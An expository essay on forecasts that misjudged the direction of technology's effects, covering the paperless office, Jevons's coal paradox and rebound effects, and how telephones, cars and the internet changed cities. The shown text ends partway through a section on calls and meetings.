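# Getting the sign wrong in forecasts of technology's societal effects

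## What does it mean to get the direction of an effect wrong?

Forecasts of a technology's societal effects predict how it will change the way people live, including where they settle, how much they work, who holds power over them and what they know. People made such forecasts about the telephone, the car, electricity, the computer and the internet, and they now make them about artificial intelligence. Forecasters have often picked the right technology, and even described its uses well, but misjudged the direction of its effect. In the 1970s, for instance, office experts foresaw electronic documents and concluded that offices would use less paper. Offices did adopt electronic documents, but American paper use kept rising until about 2000.

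A directional forecast is a claim that a technology's net effect will be to raise or lower some outcome, whatever the size of the change. The net effect is the difference between the outcome with the technology and what it would have been without it, and it is the sum of direct and indirect effects. The direct effect is what the technology does where people use it, before prices, behaviour and institutions adjust. For example, an e-mail replaces a typed memo. Indirect effects follow from the adjustments, as when people write more messages because writing them has become easy, and print some of them. A directional forecast is a sign error if the net effect is in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

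Forecasters can also be wrong about the size or timing of an effect, or about whether a technology will arrive at all. Tenner (1988) recounts in *The Paradoxical Proliferation of Paper* that when Xerox introduced its 914 photocopier in 1959, a leading consulting firm estimated that the whole United States would need no more than five thousand. The firm understood that offices would make copies but far underestimated how many, which is an error of size. A forecast is wrong about timing when it predicts the right change for the wrong decade and little happens in the meantime. Tenner's examples of technologies that never arrived include the nuclear-powered convertible, whose effect on the suburbs can't be checked because nobody ever drove one.

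Policymakers need to know the direction of an effect before its size. Suppose an environmental agency subsidises office computers in 1980 to save trees, expecting each computer to cut paper use by 1,000 sheets a year. If each one actually cuts it by 200, the subsidy still saves a fifth as much paper as planned, and the agency can ask whether that is worth the money. It may not be, so an error in size can also make a policy fail. But if each computer adds 200 sheets a year, every further computer increases paper use, and so does spending more on the subsidy, which is the usual response to disappointing results.

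### The paperless office

Whether a forecast counts as wrong depends on four choices: which outcome to measure, in which place or population, over what period, and compared with what. The paperless office is a good example because named people forecast it in print and statistics on paper use cover decades.

Infostory's *The Paperless Office of the Future, Still* (2011) collects quotations going back to January 1970, when the trade magazine *Administrative Management* predicted that electronic devices would largely replace memos, letters and forms by the end of the decade. In June 1975 *BusinessWeek* reported that Vincent Giuliano, of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, expected business use of paper for records and correspondence to be declining by 1980 and most record-handling to be electronic by 1990.

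By the late 1980s the paperless office had become a joke. Calvert (1987) wrote in *The paperless office* that offices were using more paper than ever. Tenner forecast the opposite of the original prediction, that electronics would "drive, not drive out, print and paper" as forcefully in the next decade as in the last. In 1993, *The Paperless Office of the Future* revived the old forecast, claiming that cheap personal computers had at last made the idea viable.

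The longest consistent American series comes from waste statistics. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Advancing Sustainable Materials Management* (2020) estimates how much printer-grade paper offices and homes throw out, whether for recycling or landfill. Discards are an imperfect stand-in for use, since paper can sit in a filing cabinet for years, but over decades the two should move together. The last column below shows the tonnage divided by the US population.

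| Year | Office-type paper discarded, thousand short tons | Pounds per head |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2,650 | 26 |
| 1980 | 4,000 | 35 |
| 1990 | 6,410 | 52 |
| 2000 | 7,420 | 53 |
| 2010 | 5,260 | 34 |
| 2018 | 3,970 | 24 |

Tonnage nearly tripled between 1970 and 2000 and then fell by 47 per cent in eighteen years.

Whether a forecast got the direction wrong depends on which outcome is measured. Giuliano's remark about paper in business is most naturally read as a forecast about tonnes of office paper, and on that reading he was wrong for a generation. But Tenner observed in 1988 that a much smaller share of the world's information was on paper than ever before, because computers were storing so much that nobody would have kept on paper. A forecast that this share would fall would have been right while the tonnage was still climbing. Taken literally, "paperless" is a far harder test, and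 The Conversation's *Still not paperless after all these years* cites a finding that only 1 per cent of European businesses had become paperless. If the outcome is paper of every kind, including boxes and tissues, there has been no lasting decline. World use quadrupled in fifty years, according to a report quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Global Paper Industry* (2019), and the United Nations' *Global Forest Products Facts and Figures 2024* puts production in 2024 at 423 million tonnes, level with the record of 2021. This last measure is easy to quote against the forecast, but it is a poor test because cardboard boxes have little to do with office computers.

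The direction of an effect can also depend on the country. The EPA figures cover one rich country that adopted computers early. A paper company's results for the first half of 2025, carried by PaperAge, show that demand for uncoated freesheet, the ordinary stock for printers and copiers, fell 8 per cent in Europe, held steady in North America and rose 6 per cent in Brazil. The company attributed the Brazilian rise to publishing, and half a year is a short time, so this is weak evidence about Brazilian offices, but it does show that a forecast about "the office" can look different depending on the country.

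Whether a forecast got the direction right depends most on when it is checked. Anyone checking Giuliano's forecast in 1980, 1990 or 2000 would have found more paper than at the previous check, while anyone checking after 2000 would have found less. Even then, the result depends on how the forecast is worded. Americans discarded more office paper in 2018 than in 1970, so use was "declining" but not yet lower than when the forecasters wrote, although the amount per person was slightly lower.

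Sources also date the turn differently, mostly because they count different things. Connect Savannah's *The paperless office* names 2000 as the American peak for office paper, and a 2008 article in *The Economist*, quoted by Infostory, said office workers' use had been falling since 2001. Conversable Economist's *The Paperless Office* (2012), by the economist Timothy Taylor, puts the start of the decline at about 2007, but for all paper in North America and Western Europe. RTM World's *Office Printing Decline Slackens* reports that Xerox's count of the digital pages its customers print was flat in 2007 and 2008 and fell 6 per cent in 2009.

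The 1975 forecast of the paperless office got the direction of the effect wrong, not just the timing. If the forecasters had simply been early, computers would have had no effect on paper use for a while. Instead, paper use rose for two decades after 1980 as computers spread, and a paper company that had closed its mills because of the forecast would have missed the best years in the industry's history. This is a better reason to reject the defence than the one given in The Conversation, which is not persuaded that George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the 1970s, was merely early, because offices still were not paperless. The defence does work for the 1970s. Paper use grew by half in that decade, but few desks had a computer even in 1980, so computers can hardly explain the growth, and the forecasters' mistake for those years was about when computers would arrive.

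The last choice is the comparison. All the figures above compare one year with another, whereas a net effect is a difference from what would have happened anyway. The two are related as follows:

change from 1980 to 2000 = (Y₁ − Y₀ in 2000) + (Y₀ in 2000 − Y in 1980)

The first bracket is the technology's net effect and the second is background growth. American office paper use rose 86 per cent over those twenty years, while real US output roughly doubled. If paper use would otherwise have kept pace with output, then computers slightly lowered it, and the forecasters had the sign right even though total use rose. If it would have kept pace with employment, which grew by less than 40 per cent, then computers raised it a good deal. We can't tell which of these is correct from the amount of paper used alone.

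The limited evidence suggests that paper use rose. Taylor cites Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper's 2002 book *The Myth of the Paperless Office*, which reported that organisations used 40 per cent more paper after introducing e-mail. This figure only compares use before and after adoption, but so large a jump at that point is hard to attribute to general growth. A column reposted on Beattie's Book Blog (2011) gives a larger figure, a 50 per cent rise in paper use per American worker during the 1990s. This is weak evidence about offices, because the EPA's office paper tonnage grew only 16 per cent in that decade, about as fast as employment.

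For the years after 2000 the worry is the reverse, that a recession caused the decline in paper use that people credit to screens, but the decline began before the financial crisis and continued after it. Recycling Today's *Office Pace* reports that American purchases of printing and writing paper fell 1.6 per cent between 2000 and 2006, while both employment and output grew. North American consumption of all paper then fell 24 per cent between 2006 and 2009. The Environmental Paper Network, which Taylor quotes, blamed mainly the financial crisis, but added that firms had adopted leaner systems they would keep. Xerox's customers printed 2 per cent fewer pages in 2011 and again in 2012. American shipments of printing and writing paper fell 8 per cent in 2025, according to Lesprom's *U.S. printing-writing paper shipments fall 11% in December 2025*.

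Andres, Zentner and Zentner (2014) made the comparison more directly in *Measuring the effect of internet adoption on paper consumption*. Using fixed effects, which control for lasting differences between countries, they found that paper use fell faster where internet access spread faster. The effect appeared in paper for newspapers, books and magazines but was not significant for sanitary paper, as one would expect if the internet was the cause. Because the result concerns reading matter more than office files, it supports the later part of the office story but doesn't prove it.

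### Verdicts and yardsticks

Five verdicts are enough for cases like this one.

- Right: the technology moved the outcome the way the forecaster said, within the time the forecaster allowed.
- Wrong: the technology moved it the other way, which is a sign error.
- Reversed later: the effect ran one way for years and then the other. Such a case is a reversal, and the verdict flips with the horizon.
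- Mixed: at the same date the effect was positive for some outcomes, groups or places and negative for others that the forecaster had lumped together.
- Undecidable: the forecaster named nothing that anyone could check, or the evidence cannot separate the technology's effect from everything else.

For American office paper, the forecast of a paperless office counts as "reversed later", because it was probably wrong from 1980 to about 2000 and has been right since. Tenner forecast the opposite for a single decade, and he was right, at least about how much paper people would use.

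A forecast can get the direction of an effect wrong only if somebody made it. An outcome that surprises people now doesn't prove that a forecast failed, because people looking back readily imagine predictions that nobody quite made. Calvert, writing only a few years after the event, called the paperless office a "rumour" and attached no name to it. According to The Conversation, Pake expected it as an inevitable result of people reading documents on computers by 1995. American Heritage's *The Myth of the Paperless Office* (2025) quotes much looser words from him in 1975: "I don't know how much hard copy I'll want in this world." He was wondering about his own habits, and the remark can't be judged right or wrong as a forecast. The futurist Alvin Toffler's 1970 remark, in the same article, that making paper copies is a primitive use of machines is an opinion about how people ought to behave.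 Giuliano's forecast counts because it has a name, an outcome and two dates. Researchers have gathered forecasts of that quality for other technologies, and ibiblio lists two collections: Ithiel de Sola Pool's 1983 book on what people expected of the telephone, and a database of early internet predictions from Elon University and the Pew Research Center's internet project.

Enough such cases make it possible to estimate how much trust a new forecast deserves before looking at its details. The past cases used for comparison are the reference class, and the base rate is how often something was true across that class. If 12 out of 20 directional forecasts proved right, the base rate is 60 per cent. This figure depends on which cases are included and how they are counted. The paperless-office forecasts of 1970, 1975 and 1993, for example, could count as three entries or as one idea repeated.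 A base rate should also be compared with the results of a naive rule, which is a simple forecast that needs no expertise. For office paper, an obvious one is "use will go on rising, as it has". In 1975 that rule would have beaten the consultants for the next twenty-five years before failing.

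## How can a technology do the opposite of what it does directly?

An e-mail that replaces a memo saves a sheet of paper, yet computers probably raised office paper use until about 2000. This can happen whenever a technology makes something cheaper or easier, because people then want more of it. The scale effect is the extra output that results from a lower price, plus the labour and material needed to produce it. This indirect effect works against the direct one, since each unit takes less labour but people buy more units.

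The size of the scale effect depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each one per cent fall in price. Suppose a workshop makes chairs, labour is its only cost and wages stay the same. A new tool raises productivity, the number of chairs a worker makes in an hour, to A times its old level. Each chair now takes 1/A as much labour, and competition pushes the price down to 1/A of what it was. If the elasticity ε is the same at every price, then, relative to their old levels:

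output = A^ε

labour = output ÷ A = A^(ε−1)

The effect on hours changes direction at ε = 1. If the tool doubles productivity, a chair costs half as much. With an elasticity of 1.5, people buy 2.83 times as many chairs and hours of work rise by 41 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only 1.41 times as many and hours fall by 29 per cent. The tool is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell the direction by studying it. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) gives the same condition for spending, which rises as the price falls if the elasticity is above one. In the workshop, hours and spending rise and fall together because everything customers spend goes on wages.

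Labour is rarely the only cost. If wages make up half the cost of a chair and timber the other half, doubling productivity lowers the price by only a quarter. When labour's share of the cost is s, the formula becomes:

labour = (1/A) × (s/A + 1 − s)^(−ε)

For a small improvement, labour now rises only if ε is greater than 1/s, which is 2 when labour is half the cost. For a doubling of productivity, ε must be greater than about 2.4. The threshold is the same if labour is the only cost but the owner keeps half the saving as profit, because the price again falls by only a quarter. If the owner keeps all the saving, the price and sales stay the same and hours halve. The owner will spend or invest the profit, which may create work outside chair-making.

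| Change in hours when productivity doubles | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is the only cost, whole saving passed on | −29% | 0 | +41% |
| Labour is half the cost, or half the saving passed on | −42% | −33% | −23% |
| None of the saving passed on | −50% | −50% | −50% |

So an elasticity above one isn't enough to show that a labour-saving machine will create work in the trade that adopts it, whether for weavers or bank tellers.

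Elasticities are also hard to estimate. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for cloud computing, in which customers rent time on remote machines. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya put the elasticity at 1.2 for early demand for Amazon's service in 2013. Later work found averages between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of customers' machines, and Brand and colleagues found about 0.5. If computers became twice as efficient and prices halved, hardware use would rise by 15 per cent at an elasticity of 1.2 and fall by 29 per cent at 0.5. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* predicts that demand for running AI models will be elastic, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. That is plausible, but the measured figures are for cloud computing in general.

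### Jevons on coal

The best-known argument of this kind is by William Stanley Jevons (1865), who wrote in *The Coal Question* that using coal more economically would increase the amount burned. He was replying to the many people in Britain who thought that better engines and furnaces would make up for a failing coal supply.

Jevons used a blast furnace to explain how saving coal can increase its use. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, the ironmaster's profits rise and attract new capital. More furnaces open, the price of iron falls and customers buy more of it. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the existing ones save. Jevons allowed that coal use might not rise within a single trade, but he thought cheaper iron would then stimulate other trades that burned coal.

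Jevons's first piece of evidence was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, and Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Newcomen, Smeaton and Watt each made engines that did more work with the same fuel. In less than a hundred years, a bushel of coal came to do ten to fifteen times as much work, and engines spread to mines, waterworks and factories that could not have afforded the old ones.

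The second was Scottish iron. Blowing hot air into the furnace instead of cold cut the coal needed for a ton of iron from seven tons to between two and two and a half. Scottish output then rose from 37,500 tons in 1830 to 1,160,000 in 1863. Jevons calculated that the coal used to make it rose from 262,500 tons to 2,320,000. He called this a tenfold increase, though his figures give a factor of 8.8.

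Coal use might have risen a lot even without the hot blast, because Scottish iron output had already nearly doubled in the 1820s. If output had kept growing at that pace and each ton of iron had still taken seven tons of coal, the furnaces would have burned about 2.1 million tons in 1863, only a tenth less than they did. Some of Scotland's growth also came at the expense of English ironworks, and coal burned in Scotland instead of Staffordshire adds nothing to the British total. But output might well have slowed without cheaper iron, and Jevons left out the coal used to work the iron and the coal burned by the industries that used it. The Scottish case shows that coal use can rise a great deal while efficiency improves, but it is weaker evidence that the improvement caused the rise.

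Jevons did not apply his argument to household coal, which was about a third of the total. He thought the coal that families saved would mostly stay in the ground for later generations. This makes sense if families had little use for more heat than it took to warm a room, whereas the demand for iron had no obvious limit. He also saw the parallel with labour, and believed that the sewing machine had raised seamstresses' wages.

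His claim about consumption held up as a directional forecast. British coal output roughly tripled between 1865 and 1913, although growth in population and trade would have raised it anyway. His wider fear, that scarce coal would end Britain's industrial growth, was a poor forecast. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* attributes this to his failure to foresee oil and hydroelectric power as substitutes for coal, and notes that John Maynard Keynes later called the projection "overstrained and exaggerated".

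### What studies of energy use find

Economists now measure how much of an expected energy saving disappears, which they call the rebound effect:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ potential saving)

If a new boiler is expected to save 100 units of energy but the household saves only 70, the rebound is 30 per cent. A rebound of 100 per cent cancels the saving, and a larger one raises energy use, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox. In the workshop example, with energy in place of labour, a 1 per cent improvement in efficiency changes energy use by (ε − 1) per cent, so the rebound equals the elasticity, ε, and backfire occurs when ε exceeds one.

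Most estimates of the rebound across whole economies are below 100 per cent. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies. The average rebound was 58 per cent in the 21 studies that used general equilibrium models, in which all prices can adjust, and 71 per cent in the 12 that used other methods. At these averages, efficiency still saves energy, but only 29 to 42 per cent of the amount expected. The results are very sensitive to the models' assumptions, however. In one model of Spain, the rebound ranged from 15 to 230 per cent depending on the values the researchers chose.

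Several studies put the rebound much closer to 100 per cent. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) estimated a rebound near 100 per cent for the United States, with savings that lasted no more than three years. *Worldwide Rebound Effects* (Bordón-Lesme, Chen and Freire González, 2025) applied one method to 43 countries and five larger regions, and found backfire from household savings in just over half of them. It used a type of model that holds prices fixed. Brockway and colleagues left such models out of their review because the models miss effects on the wider economy.

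It is still unclear whether backfire is common. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, notes that a 2009 review found too little evidence to decide. He thought newer work pointed to a large rebound but needed confirming, and Stern (2025), in *The rebound effect*, still describes researchers arguing on both sides. The evidence so far doesn't support Jevons's claim as a general rule, but it suggests that forecasts based on the direct effect alone will predict about twice the energy savings that actually occur, or more.

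Rising energy use doesn't prove backfire either. According to Brockway and colleagues, world energy use grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1971 and 2018 while output grew by 3.1 per cent. Energy use could have grown that much with a rebound of 60 per cent, because efficiency gains would have slowed the growth without stopping it.

### Complements and bottlenecks

Two things are substitutes if making one cheaper reduces use of the other, and complements if it increases use of the other. Forecasters often see a new device do an old one's job and conclude that the two are substitutes. In the eighteenth century the Coalbrookdale ironworks in Shropshire used a water-wheel to blow air into its furnace. Water was scarce, so, Jevons recounts, the works used a steam engine to pump water back up to the pond that fed the wheel. At Bilston in Staffordshire, John Wilkinson had a steam engine drive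 the blast directly and needed no wheel. The engine was therefore a complement to the water-wheel at Coalbrookdale and a substitute for it at Bilston. A telephone call can likewise replace one meeting and lead to another.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI, that cheap machine prediction makes human judgement more valuable, especially where somebody is liable for mistakes. If so, a forecaster who expects AI's takeover of prediction from people to reduce demand for those who act on the predictions may have the direction wrong.

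Bottlenecks can also change the direction of a technology's effect. Once English ironmasters could smelt with coal, fuel no longer limited their output, but many lacked the power to drive the blast. One furnace in the Newcastle district closed around the end of the eighteenth century because the stream that turned its wheel kept running short.

Suppose a consultancy's reports each take six hours to draft and four to check, and software cuts the drafting to one hour. The cost of a report halves, and with a demand elasticity of 1.5, clients order 2.83 times as many. For each report the firm used to sell, total work rises from ten hours to about fourteen, with drafting falling from six hours to under three and checking rising from four to over eleven. But if the firm can't find more checkers, it can't sell more reports, so drafting falls to one hour and total work halves. With the same elasticity,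 total work can therefore rise or fall depending on the supply of checkers.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) makes this point about using AI to evaluate people's work or other machines' output. The relevant price is that of a usable evaluation, including human review and setup. If these cost more than the AI itself, organisations may not evaluate much more when the AI becomes cheaper. The same may be true if the law limits automation or if they have little else worth evaluating.

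### Responses by rivals, governments and the public

The first firm or country to adopt a technology may gain at the expense of others, so its experience can be a poor guide to what happens when everyone adopts it. Models of the same 5 per cent improvement in industrial energy efficiency give a rebound above 130 per cent for Scotland and about 30 per cent for the United Kingdom. Brockway and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to electricity exports, since Scotland can sell a lot of extra power to England and Wales while the UK sells little abroad. A forecaster who generalised from Scotland would wrongly predict that greater efficiency would raise energy use across the UK. Jevons saw that such advantages also fade, because foreign manufacturers could copy any fuel-saving method. Ironmasters on the Continent and in the United States were reusing waste furnace gases before the British took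 up the practice in 1845.

Governments can cancel an indirect effect or create one. Santetti describes a model of Austrian households in which the rebound was 65 per cent and a 43 per cent tax on fossil fuels removed it. An existing efficiency standard can also reverse the effect of an invention, according to work by Fullerton and Ta that Stern reports. Suppose every car must do 50 miles to the gallon, and somebody invents a cheaper way to reach that figure. Cars already meet the standard, so they become cheaper rather than more efficient. People then buy and drive more of them, and fuel use rises. Without the standard, the same invention might have saved fuel.

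Forecasts of AI use depend on policy in the same way. *Position* (2026) argues for a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. In response to the objection that the tax would suppress the extra demand that falling prices bring, it suggests starting the tax only once AI is transforming economic growth. Forecasting AI use after that point therefore partly means forecasting whether a government will adopt such a tax.

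A forecast can also defeat itself by prompting people to prevent what it predicts. Monthly Review mentions the furore that Jevons's book caused in Parliament. If Parliament had responded by rationing coal, consumption might have fallen because people believed his forecast that it would rise. That didn't happen. His fears about scarcity can't be excused as self-defeating either, since they proved wrong more because of other fuels than because of anything Parliament did.

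This kind of response more often makes a forecast wrong about the size of an effect than about its direction. Suppose an economist warns that a machine will put 20,000 people out of work, and the government retrains 12,000 of them for jobs they would not otherwise have found. That leaves 8,000 out of work, so the forecast was too high, but it was right about the direction. The direction reverses only if the response more than cancels the effect, and governments usually stop once a problem has gone away.

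Individuals are more likely to overshoot, because none of them sees how many others are reacting. If forecasters predict that software will lower accountants' pay, so many students may avoid the profession that a shortage raises it. The same reaction would help a forecast of fewer accountants come true. A technology's net effect includes people's responses to it, so an unconditional forecast that fails because of those responses still counts as wrong. A forecast that includes the condition "unless the government acts" should be judged only if the government didn't act.

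### Why the sum is hard to predict

Even if we know the direction of each effect, we may not know the direction of their sum. Suppose a technology directly removes 10,000 jobs from a region, and the best estimate is that its indirect effects will add 12,000, with a standard deviation of 5,000. If the estimate's uncertainty is normally distributed, the net effect has a mean of +2,000 jobs and a standard deviation of 5,000, so the probability of a net gain is about 66 per cent.

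The analyst in this example knows that the direct effect is negative and can be 99 per cent sure that the indirect effect is positive, but the probability that the total rises is only two in three. To be 95 per cent sure of a rise, the analyst would have to cut the standard deviation from 5,000 to about 1,200 by estimating the indirect effect to within roughly a tenth. Studies of energy rebound are far less precise than that. If the direct effect is also uncertain, with an independent standard deviation of 5,000, the probability of a rise drops to 61 per cent.

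The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market* describes economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's account of automation, in which it displaces workers from some tasks but raises demand for them in the remaining tasks and creates new ones. They warn that displacement can outweigh the other effects when a machine is only slightly better value than the person it replaces, as with automated call centres. In 2019 Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb concluded that nobody could assess AI's net effect on labour, even in the short run, because most applications both raised and lowered demand for it.

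Careful measurement can settle the question in one place without settling it elsewhere. *Energy Efficiency and Local Macro Rebound Effects* (Munyehirwe, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, 2025) studied a pilot project in Rwanda that subsidised efficient cookstoves in randomly chosen villages. When some households need less fuel, its local price may fall and their neighbours may burn more. The paper concludes that these market responses take different forms depending on local conditions.

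### When the direction is easy to predict

The direction is much easier to predict when one effect is far larger than the rest. If the indirect effects in the jobs example were expected to add 3,000 jobs instead of 12,000, with the same standard deviation, the probability of a net loss would be 92 per cent. The dominant effect can also be indirect. Where a mine had no steam engine because the old ones burned too much coal, there was no coal use for a more efficient engine to reduce, so installing one could only increase it.

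Saturated demand also makes forecasting easier. When people already have nearly as much of something as they want, a lower price hardly increases sales, so the direct effect determines the direction of the overall change. With an elasticity of 0.1, doubling productivity cuts hours of work by 46 per cent. This holds only for the saturated product, because people spend the money they save on other things. In the Austrian model, extra use of the cheaper energy service accounted for a rebound of only 8 to 12 per cent, and most of the 65 per cent came from other effects. People also fill the time they save. *Expert Assessment* (2025) gives the example of a household robot whose owner uses the free hours to travel. A forecaster could easily predict that the robot will reduce housework, but would find it much harder to predict whether it will reduce the household's energy use.

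Over a short period, the direct effect is usually the safer guide. A machine can replace a worker as soon as it is running, while new factories, habits and laws take years. Jevons accepted that new machinery puts people out of work "for the moment", and expected employment to grow only later. Santetti estimated that energy savings in the United States lasted up to three years before rising demand cancelled nearly all of them. The rebound doesn't always grow with time, though. Brockway and colleagues point out that lower energy prices can discourage investment in supply, which later pushes prices back up and shrinks the rebound. Adetutu and colleagues found a large rebound at first and a negative one later across 55 countries, but Brockway and colleagues consider that result difficult to interpret and at odds with the other studies.

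## Did the telephone, the car and the internet spread cities out or draw people in?

Cheaper travel and communication let people live further apart but also make a distant centre easier to reach, so they could either spread cities out or draw people in. In *The History of the Telephone* (1910), the journalist Herbert Casson wrote that whether the telephone did more to concentrate population or to scatter it was "a question that has not yet been examined", although the United States already had seven million telephones. Casson described effects in both directions and did not forecast which would be stronger.

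The question is hard to answer partly because people can gather in large urban regions while spreading out within them. According to the US Census Bureau, 28 per cent of Americans lived in metropolitan areas in 1910, three-quarters of them in the central cities. By 2000 the figure was 80 per cent, and more than three-fifths of those people lived in suburbs. A forecaster in 1910 could have correctly predicted either that Americans would leave the countryside for large urban regions or that those regions would spread out.

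### The telephone

Casson thought the telephone had made the skyscraper possible. Without it, messengers would have had to carry every order and question between floors and across town. He also described the foreman of a Pittsburgh coal company talking by telephone from an underground office to the president of the Steel Trust, on the twenty-first floor of a New York skyscraper. Once managers could telephone the works, they no longer had to be beside it and could move close to bankers, lawyers and other managers.

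Ithiel de Sola Pool wrote in *Communications Technology and Land Use* (1980) that the telephone helped firms separate their offices from their factories around 1900, and the offices gathered downtown. By the middle of the century telephones were available almost everywhere, and households and employers used them to leave the centre, some for places beyond the suburbs. The geographer Jean Gottmann, quoted in Moss's *Technology and Cities* (1998), called this a "dual impact" on offices.

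The telephone both spread cities out and drew people in, because it reduced the need for different kinds of proximity at different times. A head office in 1900 needed to be near its factory and near other offices. The telephone could replace a manager's daily walk through the factory more easily than it could replace a negotiation with a banker, so the office moved closer to the banker. Varnelis adds in *Centripetal City* that downtown could become so dense only because homes and factories moved out, with the help of the telephone and the commuter railway.

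It is much harder to say how much of it was due to the telephone. Pool pointed out that every trend he found in communications had appeared in transport at the same time. Trains brought workers downtown while the telephone was helping offices cluster there, and cars took people out while the telephone was helping them leave. His account shows how the telephone could have had each effect, but it can't show how large either was.

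In 1901 the novelist H. G. Wells called the telephone "a very potent auxiliary" to the forces spreading cities out. On Pool's account, the telephone first concentrated offices and then helped both homes and workplaces to disperse. Pool himself forecast, more cautiously, that if scarce, expensive energy pushed people back into compact cities, better telecommunications might offset the pressure. Oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, so this forecast was never properly tested.

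### The car and the spreading city

Wells expected faster transport to matter more than the telephone. He assumed that few people would ever travel more than an hour each way to work. A city of walkers could therefore extend only about four miles from its centre, and a city that used horses about eight. At 30 miles an hour, a city could extend 30 miles, and the area within reach would grow from the walkers' 50 square miles to more than 2,800.

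Wells had previously believed the opposite. London's population had grown sevenfold in a century, so he had assumed it would do so again and people would live in gigantic tenements. He changed his mind when he considered why the great cities had grown. Railways and steamships had brought trade to the centre, and workers had followed it, but most still had to live within walking distance. Quick local transport would remove that limit. He thought that by 2000 a Londoner might choose to live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter.

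He was right that homes would move outward. Inner London's population fell from about 4.5 million in 1901 to about 2.5 million in 1981, and Manhattan's fell from 2.3 million in 1910 to 1.4 million in 1980, while the regions around them grew. But he expected London and Berlin to pass 20 million people and New York probably to reach 40 million. Berlin has fewer than 4 million, and New York's whole metropolitan area had about 20 million in 2020. He also expected many businessmen to give up their city offices and bargain by telephone from their libraries, but few did so during the rest of the century.

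The architect Frank Lloyd Wright said in 1923 that the big city was "no longer modern", and *Metropolis Unbound* counts him among the few who foresaw decentralisation. His remark is much harder to check than Wells's forecast, which gave distances and a date.

*Did Highways Cause Suburbanization?* (2007), by the economist Nathaniel Baum-Snow, found that each new interstate highway through an American central city cut the city's population by about 18 per cent. Central cities might have lost people even without the car, because families were getting smaller and richer and wanted more room, so Baum-Snow compared cities that received different numbers of highways. Growing suburbs can also lead governments to build roads, so he used the routes in a 1947 national plan, which was drawn up largely to link cities and serve defence. The total population of central cities fell by 17 per cent between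 1950 and 1990, and he estimated that it would have grown by about 8 per cent without the interstates. On this evidence, Wells's forecast about homes was right, for roughly the reason he gave.

### Cleaner, quieter and emptier streets

Forecasts about the car's effect on streets, rather than on the spread of cities, were also optimistic. In 1895 the American trade magazine *The Horseless Age* predicted that it would make streets cleaner and quieter, with fewer jams and accidents. In 1899 *Scientific American* described a future in which light vehicles on rubber tyres would move swiftly and almost silently over streets free of dust and smell.

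These forecasts were sensible about the direct effect. A car takes up less of the road than a horse and carriage, leaves no manure and has no iron shoes to clatter on the paving. If one car had replaced each carriage, the streets would have been quieter and had more room. But Americans had about 8,000 cars in 1900 and 23 million in 1930. That year, New York's Noise Abatement Commission reported that traffic was the largest source of noise complaints, and more than 30,000 Americans died in road accidents.

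Cities responded to the jams by building more roads, and planners often forecast that the new roads would relieve them. Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner tested that idea in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), using data on American metropolitan areas from 1983, 1993 and 2003. They found that a 10 per cent increase in the length of interstate lanes led to about 10 per cent more driving on them. Since

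traffic per lane = distance driven ÷ length of lanes

the two increases cancel, and each lane is as busy as before. Governments tend to build roads where they expect traffic, which could produce the same pattern, so Duranton and Turner also predicted each area's roads from the 1947 highway plan, railway routes of 1898 and the paths of early explorers. The result held. Most of the new traffic came from residents driving more, from lorries and from people moving in, and little of it from other roads.

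New roads can still be worth building, because people value the extra journeys. But forecasts that new roads would reduce congestion in such places have usually been wrong. The early street forecasts are rated "mixed" because the car rid cities of manure but brought exhaust fumes and made streets busier and noisier.

### The "death of distance"

Forecasts that computers would empty cities began well before the internet reached the public. According to Moss, the geographer Ronald Abler thought in 1970 that advances in transmitting information might soon let decision-makers leave metropolitan centres. Alvin Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980) described an "electronic cottage" in which people would work from home, and suggested that the biggest office towers might stand half empty within his readers' lifetimes.

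The forecasts grew bolder in the 1990s. In 1991 the technology writer George Gilder asked why anyone would commute once every home had a computer on a global fibre network, according to Elon University's database of early internet predictions. In 1994 he wrote in *National Review* that "great cities will hollow out" as the ablest people retreated to the countryside, and in 1995 he called cities "leftover baggage from the industrial era". Frances Cairncross gave the idea its best-known name in *The Death of Distance* (1997), but she expected cities to lose office work and still thrive as places for entertainment and culture.

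Some people disagreed at the time. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, wrote in 1995 that "modern technology does not doom the city", because it does not change human nature. According to Elon University's entry on him, he also agreed with the writer Peter Huber that every important activity will always have a hub, which Gelernter took to mean a city.

New York grew instead of hollowing out, from 7.3 million people in 1990 to 8.8 million in 2020. Much of that growth came from immigration and falling crime, so it doesn't show that the internet helped. To judge the sign of the internet's effect, we need to know whether electronic contact replaced meetings in person or led to more of them.

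### Why more calls can mean more meetings

In *Information Technology and the Future of Cities*, Gaspar and Glaeser (1996) model how people decide how many contacts to have and whether to deal with each electronically or in person. Cities are useful in the model because they make it easier to meet in person. When telecommunications improve, people replace some meetings with calls, but they also make more contacts, and some of those contacts lead to meetings.

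Suppose a consultant has 40 clients and meets each of them five times a year, making 200 meetings. Video calls then replace two of the five. With the same clients, she would hold only 120 meetings. But if calls also help her find and keep 70 clients, she holds 210, even though she sees each client less often. If calls replace a share r of the meetings with each contact, then total meetings rise only when

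new number of contacts ÷ old number > 1/(1 − r)

In her case r is 0.4, so she needs at least 67 clients. If calls replaced four of the five meetings, she would need more than 200.

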